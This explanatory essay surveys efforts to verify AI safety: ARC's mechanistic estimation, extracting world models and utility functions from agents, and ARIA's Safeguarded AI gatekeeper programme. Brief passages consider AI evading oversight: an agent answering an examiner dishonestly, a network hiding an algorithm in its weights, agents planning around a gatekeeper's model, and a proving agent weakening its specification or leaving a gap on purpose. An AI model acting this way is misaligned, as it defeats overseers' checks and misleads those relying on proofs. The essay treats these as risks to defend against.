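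For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions were sometimes as accurate as random testing with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 test runs, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, while that many test runs would usually not produce the event even once. However, the advantage shrinks in deeper networks, and the unoptimised code often takes longer to run than testing does.

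The bigger limitation is that these networks are untrained. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and training to the much harder inductive step. Training can create specific relationships among many units, and the current algorithm does not account for them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has much more modest results on trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For one with 10 weights, ARC derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights alone, which closely matches the measured rate. The largest network that the team more or less fully understands has 32 weights. In one with 432 weights, they worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do but could not turn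 this into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. They would consider it a major breakthrough to match random testing on that network. Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026) still describes this goal as surprisingly difficult.

Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a transformer with 8,300 weights, while ARC is stuck on a model with 432. The two projects differ in their tasks, model designs and standards of success. The medium proof for *K* = 4 gives a bound 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy, whereas an estimate from 100 random tests would typically be within 0.3 points. The bound is certain, but ARC wants a method at least as accurate as random testing.

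### What an estimate cannot guarantee

Gross and colleagues' bound holds for the particular transformer they analysed, whatever its weights. ARC's theorem bounds the error only on average over randomly chosen weights, so the estimate for any one network could be far too high or too low. If the analysis in the three-condition example missed a common cause that makes the conditions always occur together, the true probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A sound verifier that could not establish independence would have to allow for this possibility.

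The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answers that such coincidences have reasons, and that a better explanation would include the common cause. But a network could make that explanation very hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights concealed an algorithm like this, studying the finished network would not uncover it. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the team does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

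ARC also does not require the estimating algorithm to check the explanation it receives. In the proofs about rearrangements, a false explanation only weakens the bound, but here it could produce a false estimate. ARC argues that some true facts about a network have no short proof. For example, training might have tried many candidates and selected a very unusual one. An algorithm that tracked the training would have this information but no short way to prove it. Checking such claims could multiply the computation by the number of weights, which is impractical for a large model. The user therefore has to trust the process that produced the explanation, and gets no certificate that a small, independent checker could confirm.

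In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every surprising behaviour of a computation has an explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and the director gives this less than even odds. The director puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, this may well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

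## Searching large networks for a world model and a utility function

Nobody can yet explain a large agent's weights the way Gross and colleagues explained the weights of their small transformers, so some researchers try to infer its world model and utility function from its behaviour. An agent that can reach many different goals presumably knows something about its environment, and one that chooses consistently presumably has something like preferences.

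### What a competent agent must encode

Training gives many agents only a policy, with no separate module for prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such a policy must still encode a predictive model if the agent is competent at enough goals. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
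- The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.
- A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the dock, then enter the corridor", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence.
- For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

If a transition has true probability *p*, the policy then determines an estimate *p̂* with

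|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

An examiner extracts the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the examiner wants to know how often the warehouse robot succeeds when it tries to leave the corridor. The robot's goal is either to turn left now and then succeed in at most *k* of ten attempts, or to turn right now and then succeed in more than *k*. Its first turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If the true probability is 0.9, the chance of at most eight successes is 26%, and the chance of at most nine is 65%. A perfect robot therefore turns right for every *k* up to 8 and left for *k* = 9, so the examiner's estimate is 9/10. An imperfect robot may switch at a different *k*, but not far from the right one, because choosing a much less likely outcome would lower its chance of success too much.

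The table gives the error bound for leaving the corridor (*p* = 0.9), for a collision in the shortcut (0.05) and for a rarer accident (0.001).

| *δ* | Goal depth *n* | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.0047 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.060 | 0.044 | 0.0063 |
| 0.9 | 10,001 | 0.013 | 0.0097 | 0.0014 |

Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But agents that pursue only the next state need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that perfect performance on these one-step goals is compatible with any transition probabilities.

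They also tried the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose at random. For agents that choose at random, *δ* must be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options and then pursues its option well already gets at least half the best possible success rate without knowing which option is more likely. The bound is also weaker, rising from 0.032 to about 0.07 for the shortcut's collision risk with *δ* = 0.1 and depth 101.

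### What an extracted model would let a verifier conclude

An extracted model has labels, unlike the agent's weights, because the examiner asks about docks and corridors. Richens and colleagues suggest using such models to check the safety of plans in environments that people cannot model well. A verifier could turn each estimate and its error bound into a range of probabilities, then prove that a policy is safe for every value in those ranges.

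That proof would depend on *δ*, which compares the agent with the best possible agent. Calculating the best possible success rate requires the transition probabilities, which the extraction is supposed to provide. Tests can estimate *δ* statistically, but an agent that answered the examiner's questions carelessly or dishonestly would violate the assumption, perhaps without anyone noticing.

The extraction can also miss rare dangers. With *δ* = 0.1 and depth 101, it returns a probability of zero for the one-in-a-thousand accident, but the theorem's bound allows a true probability of up to about 2%. A verifier that treated the zero as exact could certify a dangerous policy as safe.

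The theorem also does not cover irreversible accidents, because it assumes that the agent can always get back to every state. In the warehouse example, a collision ends the run, so the theorem would apply only if someone always repaired the robot and returned it to the dock.

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. The extraction procedure estimates the environment's real probabilities, which may differ from the agent's beliefs. The same procedure recovers the agent's own model if we assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. But a verifier would want to establish that the agent has such a model and follows it.

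### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

Predicting well is weaker evidence of a world model than achieving long and varied goals. The Manhattan directions model that Quanta Magazine described comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The team trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through a street map with 4,580 intersections. Some learned from shortest paths, some from shortest paths with slightly altered street lengths, and some from random walks.

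The models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all their predicted next turns were legal. A linear probe, a simple formula trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity, usually identified the current intersection. The transformer trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

However, legal moves can be easy to produce. Suppose two players drop discs into a board with seven columns of 1,000 cells until it is full. A program that ignores the discs already played and picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

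Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the transformer should allow the same onward journeys after both. If they lead to different places and an onward journey is possible from only one of them, the transformer should allow that journey only after the route that leads there.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Treats two routes to the same place alike | Recognises journeys possible from only one of two places |
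|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | About 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | About 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The team also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk transformer's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the team added errors to correct routes at the transformer's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

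These faults affected performance once the team forced detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn that the transformer ranked lowest, the shortest-path transformer's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. At a 10% chance, it fell to 6%. The random-walk transformer was much more robust, with 74% of its routes staying valid even when random legal turns replaced three-quarters of its choices.

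None of this contradicts the extraction theorem, which applies only to agents that stay competent across many goals. The shortest-path transformer is not such an agent, since a few detours are enough to get it lost.

Language models had a similar weakness. GPT-4 solved all the three-person seating puzzles it was given, but treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. Current models are far more capable and might be more consistent, but a high score on the puzzles would not show that they are.

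Vafa, Chang and colleagues later trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Under Newton's laws, these positions follow from the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. To test whether the transformer had learned this structure, the team trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet.

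Its force predictions were poor. The team then used a program that searches for formulas to describe the predictions, and the program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these laws depended only on a single mass, not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The strange formulas probably mean little, since such a program will fit some formula to any poor predictions. The transformer might also contain the right quantities in a form that the further training failed to use. But a verifier would have had no single law of gravity to check.

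Experiments with the board game Othello suggest one way this happens. When Vafa and colleagues trained game-playing models further to reconstruct the board, the models often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal next moves right. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, so training a model to predict moves does little to make it distinguish them at that point. A robot's learned model could similarly merge two situations that look the same for the next step, even if a forklift arrives later in only one of them.

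### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred, requiring it to answer A or B. Because answers can depend on the order of the options, they asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

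They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of each outcome *x* varies randomly around a mean *μ*(*x*) with standard deviation *σ*(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*(*x*)² + *σ*(*y*)²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the language model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The fitting program adjusts the means and standard deviations until such predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

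Larger models made more coherent choices. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random preferences would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Utilities fitted to the larger models' choices also predicted their other choices better, and these models valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

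Some of the fitted values were disturbing. In the utility function fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, although the model's answers to direct questions may deny such preferences.

The forced choice may create some of this apparent decisiveness. When 24 language models in *Mind the Gap* (2026) could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so for 48% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences, depending on the model. A fitted utility function assigns numbers even where a model would leave the comparison undecided.

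Mazeika and colleagues found that their results held under translation, rewording and changed labels. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) changed the task instead, having five models make the same kinds of choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates between them shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn an exchange rate of ten lives for one into about four for one, or 25 for one.

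In a related test, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare countries on traits such as culture and democracy. The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, changed its answers significantly in 15 of 60 comparisons between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive of the five, did so in 33. More capable models may therefore be more coherent within one task without being more stable across tasks. In surveys of cultural values, even trivial changes in question format often moved models' answers more than real cultural differences move people's, according to *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025).

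A related problem affects AI assistants that ask a language model what a person would want. If the model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested relations of this kind and concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the judgments. This finding concerns models' estimates of other people's preferences, so it does not directly refute Mazeika and colleagues. But an assistant that relied on such estimates could act on a different utility function depending on how it phrased the question.

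### Why a good fit does not reveal a component

A fitted utility function describes an agent's choices, but the agent may make those choices without computing utilities. Suppose a robot's program contains only the rule "take the corridor if it is open, otherwise the shortcut, otherwise wait". Utilities of 3 for the corridor, 2 for the shortcut and 1 for waiting describe its choices perfectly, but the program contains no such numbers. Richens and colleagues note that one can even assign a utility function and a world model to an agent that acts at random.

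Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence of an internal component. They trained linear probes to predict the fitted utilities from the language models' internal activity, and in larger models the probes did almost as well as the fitted utilities. The activity therefore contains information about the utilities, but this does not establish that the model uses that information to choose. Similarly, the Manhattan probes could find the intersection even though the implied map was incoherent. It would be stronger evidence if changing the internal quantity changed the model's choices as the utility function predicts.

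*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models' preferences affect their behaviour in other tasks. For seven models, fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model in the prompt that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low.

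Judges who could not see the promises preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, since 77% of the time the judges preferred the version written after a direct appeal for effort. The models also responded to some promises, because when the sponsor offered to fund something harmful, their entries won only about 40% of comparisons with entries written without a sponsor. The fitted rankings did not act as a general motive, though they could still influence decisions that Zhou and Ackerman did not test.

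A verifier could easily check a table of 500 fitted utilities for unacceptable exchange rates, but the result would apply only to A-or-B questions in one setting. To extend it to the agent, the verifier would have to prove that the network's choices follow the table for every prompt and task, which is another proof about a large network.

### Byrnes's objection and the replies

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes doubts that people could keep up with a learned world model even if they could read parts of it. Byrnes imagines a future AI that learns and plans as the human brain does. Programmers would write its reward function, but the AI would learn its world model, which would be a huge, unlabelled structure. Some entries might be impossible to explain, like the thousands of unspoken rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson uses. Others might take careful study,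 and there could be millions of them. At one minute per entry, ten million entries would take one person about 83 years, working 2,000 hours a year.

The AI would also keep learning, so its world model and desires would keep changing. Its owners would have to pause it repeatedly to reanalyse it, and a less careful company that let its AI run at full speed could overtake them. Byrnes supports interpretability as one part of a safety plan but objects to relying on it alone.

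Software might do much of the labelling, but the evidence so far is mixed. When researchers analysed the small story-writing model with crosscoders, the features captured most of the first layer's contribution but little of the last layer's. Even if almost every unit in a network had a single function that people could understand, a verifier would still need to know how the units work together. It would also need exact definitions and error rates, which a label such as "responds to forklifts" does not provide.

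Engineers may also need to label only the quantities in their specification. A probe that reads the distance to the nearest worker can ignore millions of other entries. Richens and colleagues' extraction procedure does not read the entries at all, because the examiner chooses the questions. Software could repeat both checks after every update, which would shorten the pauses that worry Byrnes. But an update may change what an internal pattern means, causing a previously accurate probe to misread it, and the extraction would again depend on the agent's competence and honesty.

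Another suggestion is to run a proposed plan through the learned world model and look for disasters before the agent acts. This is easier if the world model is separate from the policy, since engineers could then test many policies in it. They would still have to recognise a disaster among unlabelled states, and a model with faults like those of the Manhattan transformers might not predict the disaster.

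Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI answer more directly that only the separate verifier's model needs checking. If a gate checks the agent's actions, the agent's own model can stay unreadable and change every second. The competitive pressure remains, because the gate will sometimes block useful actions that a competitor without one could take. If the agent learns to make plans whose effects the verifier's model leaves out, engineers could extend that model with predictions extracted from the agent, but the gate would then share the agent's mistakes.

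## The UK Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

In mid-2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to find out whether a separate, readable model can keep an unreadable agent in check. The programme's central product was to be a gatekeeper, which ARIA described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, using scientific world models and mathematical proofs. An agent could act only if a proof showed that its action met the specification.

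The programme also had the political aim of building agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through gatekeepers. ARIA wanted to do this by showing that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees.

| Part | Plan in 2024 | Plan since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | A language and platform for world models, specifications and certificates | The same, with a wider scope and more money |
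| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to develop AI that helps experts write models and trains verifiable controllers | None |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications and similar fields | Cybersecurity first, other fields later |

### Two cancellations

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than expected, so ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the skills the award was meant to fund. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win, and a colleague's question, "What if we just stop it right now?", prompted the decision.

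In 2026 ARIA made its second cancellation, dropping a planned call for physical applications such as power grids. It had wanted to demonstrate that a gatekeeper is a much safer way to release AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan made sense only if companies might hold back their most dangerous models, and the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, now calls that hypothesis false. Neither cancellation followed from a failed proof, and ARIA does not report that anyone tried to build a full gatekeeper and found it unworkable.

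Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to tooling. In it, Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society's systems harder to break. Most of the proofs will now cover software that someone might use an AI agent to attack, instead of what an AI agent does, as originally planned.

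### The toolkit

The first part of the toolkit is a common modelling language. A full model of the warehouse would need probabilities for the delays, a range of possible behaviours for the workers, differential equations for a braking forklift and a neural network for the robot's controller. Engineers usually write each of these in a different formalism. Ammann wants one language that can express them all and join them together. It is based on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. Circuits, state machines and probabilistic models can all be drawn as diagrams of connected parts, and category theory supplies rules for connecting them. Ammann compares this goal to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of most databases.

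ARIA funded 22 theory projects for this work. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, they are meant to jointly produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. At least seven had closed by September 2026.

One kind of specification in the thesis limits how much an action may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For the robot, the limit might be that making deliveries raises the chance of a worker getting hurt by at most one in a million, compared with leaving the robot at the dock. This is fairer than a flat limit because warehouses have accidents without robots too, but the verifier then needs a believable model of what happens both with and without the deliveries.

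The second part is a database for AI agents that write proofs in parallel. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised £14.2 million for the database and the human interface, to be shared by three to six teams. The database would accept a claim only with a valid proof. To store the statement "the corridor policy never leads to a collision", an agent would have to attach a certificate, such as the list "dock, corridor, station", which the database would check before saving anything. If an engineer later added a side door to the corridor, the database would recheck only the claims that depend on the corridor. For neural controllers, it would store learned certificates, such as the Lyapunov functions for quadrotors, with the models they refer to. If a certificate failed, the agents would receive the counterexample for their next attempt.

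The third part helps people check what the proofs assume. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. An auditing tool could search for runs that satisfy the specification but that the owner would not want, such as a robot reaching the station with a crushed parcel. Other planned tools would help people state requirements they had left implicit, or warn them when the real environment stops behaving like the model.

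How much risk is acceptable is not a technical question, and the workers may disagree with the warehouse owner about it. ARIA also funds research on how groups can deliberate or bargain over a specification for this reason. A regulator also needs a reason to believe that a proof applies to the system a company actually runs and not to a different version.

### Why cybersecurity came first

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, restricts its claims to "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending data to a machine. Here the verifier's world model describes a processor and its software. Both were designed by people, so in principle they can be described exactly, unlike a warehouse worker. If a proof covers every input, no input within the model can violate the proven property.

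The description is still hard to get right. Processor manuals run to hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and their ambiguities become apparent when two chips behave differently. The call also excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical leaks, such as information revealed by a chip's timing. ARIA cites estimates that purely cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

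The funded teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the last week goes to choosing a harder target. ARIA pays for the attacks because a specification may be incomplete or the list of threats may omit a real one. By November 2026, ARIA had chosen eight projects and given them £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Applications remain open, and the programme ends in late 2027.

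The programme has published few results so far. Nine teams won funding for the original applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, which studies drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA's pages give no figures for verified controllers, certified bounds on physical risks or cybersecurity components that survived an attack. The cybersecurity projects were not due to start until September 2026, so it is too early to judge them.

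### What AI has done to the cost of proofs

The strongest evidence for the programme's new direction comes from verification projects outside it. Verifying the seL4 kernel's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, a rate of roughly 340 lines per person-year. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem, and the team included Gross and Agrawal, who had earlier written compact proofs about small transformers. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see if it crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and then proved that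 no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), and the attempt exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

A few weeks later, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs about the messaging protocol Signal. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, including a proof of forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. Writing that much proof at CompCert's pace would have taken about 390 person-years, though AI-written proofs may be wordier than human ones. The proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof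 Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

A similar change took place in pure mathematics, where Anthropic's agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a task that mathematicians had expected to take several years. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in the process, SiliconANGLE reports. According to Anthropic, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. They succeeded after moving to a shared platform that recorded which theorems depended on which. This gives some support to ARIA's decision to back a database built for agents, although it also shows that others are already building such tools.

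### Did the help come too late?

Dickson predicted that AI would get better at finding proofs but would not produce good models of biology or society before the dangers arrived. AI has since improved at finding proofs faster than even ARIA expected. The second part of the prediction is still open, because these proofs were about whole numbers, processors and a protocol with a published design, and none of them needed a model of biology or society.

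AI-written models are less reliable than AI-written proofs, even for software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), by two employees of a verification company, describes a test in which Claude had to model Etcd, a program that keeps copies of data consistent across several machines. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd is based on, which passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across frontier AI models, such specifications scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program. An AI asked to model a particular drone might likewise return the equations of an ideal one. Newer AIs may do better, but a model of an epidemic would still be harder to check than a model of software, which engineers can compare with the code by running both on the same inputs.

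Dickson's pessimism about timing looks justified so far for gatekeepers, since companies released high-risk models before anyone had a gatekeeper to put in front of them. In cybersecurity, the delay was much shorter. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a model had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, one of the most carefully secured operating systems, and by October another model had proved properties of 123 libraries. Ammann argues in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that AI bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but that defenders also need time to install each fix. Proofs could remove that disadvantage for the classes of bug they cover, if their use spreads quickly enough.

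### What people still have to trust

People can leave the search for proofs to AI without having to trust it, because a small program such as Lean's kernel checks the result. But this check confirms only that a statement follows from its assumptions.

Tolmach and Klaus describe a case in which researchers asked an AI tool to write a false claim in Lean. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural-number power of 3 equals 5. Because the assumption can never hold, anything follows from it, including 51, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. A robot's specification could fail in the same way if the model's assumptions contradicted each other, because every policy would then pass.

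Such errors are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit a benchmark of 161 programming tasks and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of them, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. AI can therefore help check specifications as well as write them, though in another study AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

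In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, and a verifier completed 49,280 separate proof tasks. Supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying by hand, but several critical defects got past the proofs.

Dalrymple expects proof checkers to be harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That holds only while the statement being proved stays fixed. An agent rewarded for finished proofs can weaken the statement if it is allowed to edit it. Chaudhuri and colleagues prevent this by having people guide and approve the specification first, after which the proving agents cannot change it. An AI that helps to draft the specification could still leave a gap, by accident or on purpose. Ammann lists whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030 as one of the programme's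 open problems.

The amount that people have to read varies widely. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. That is 250 times shorter than the proofs, but one person reading 100 lines an hour would still need more than six weeks. Nobody knows how long an adequate description of a warehouse would be, and even careful readers could not tell from it whether its numbers, such as the shortcut's collision risk, were right.
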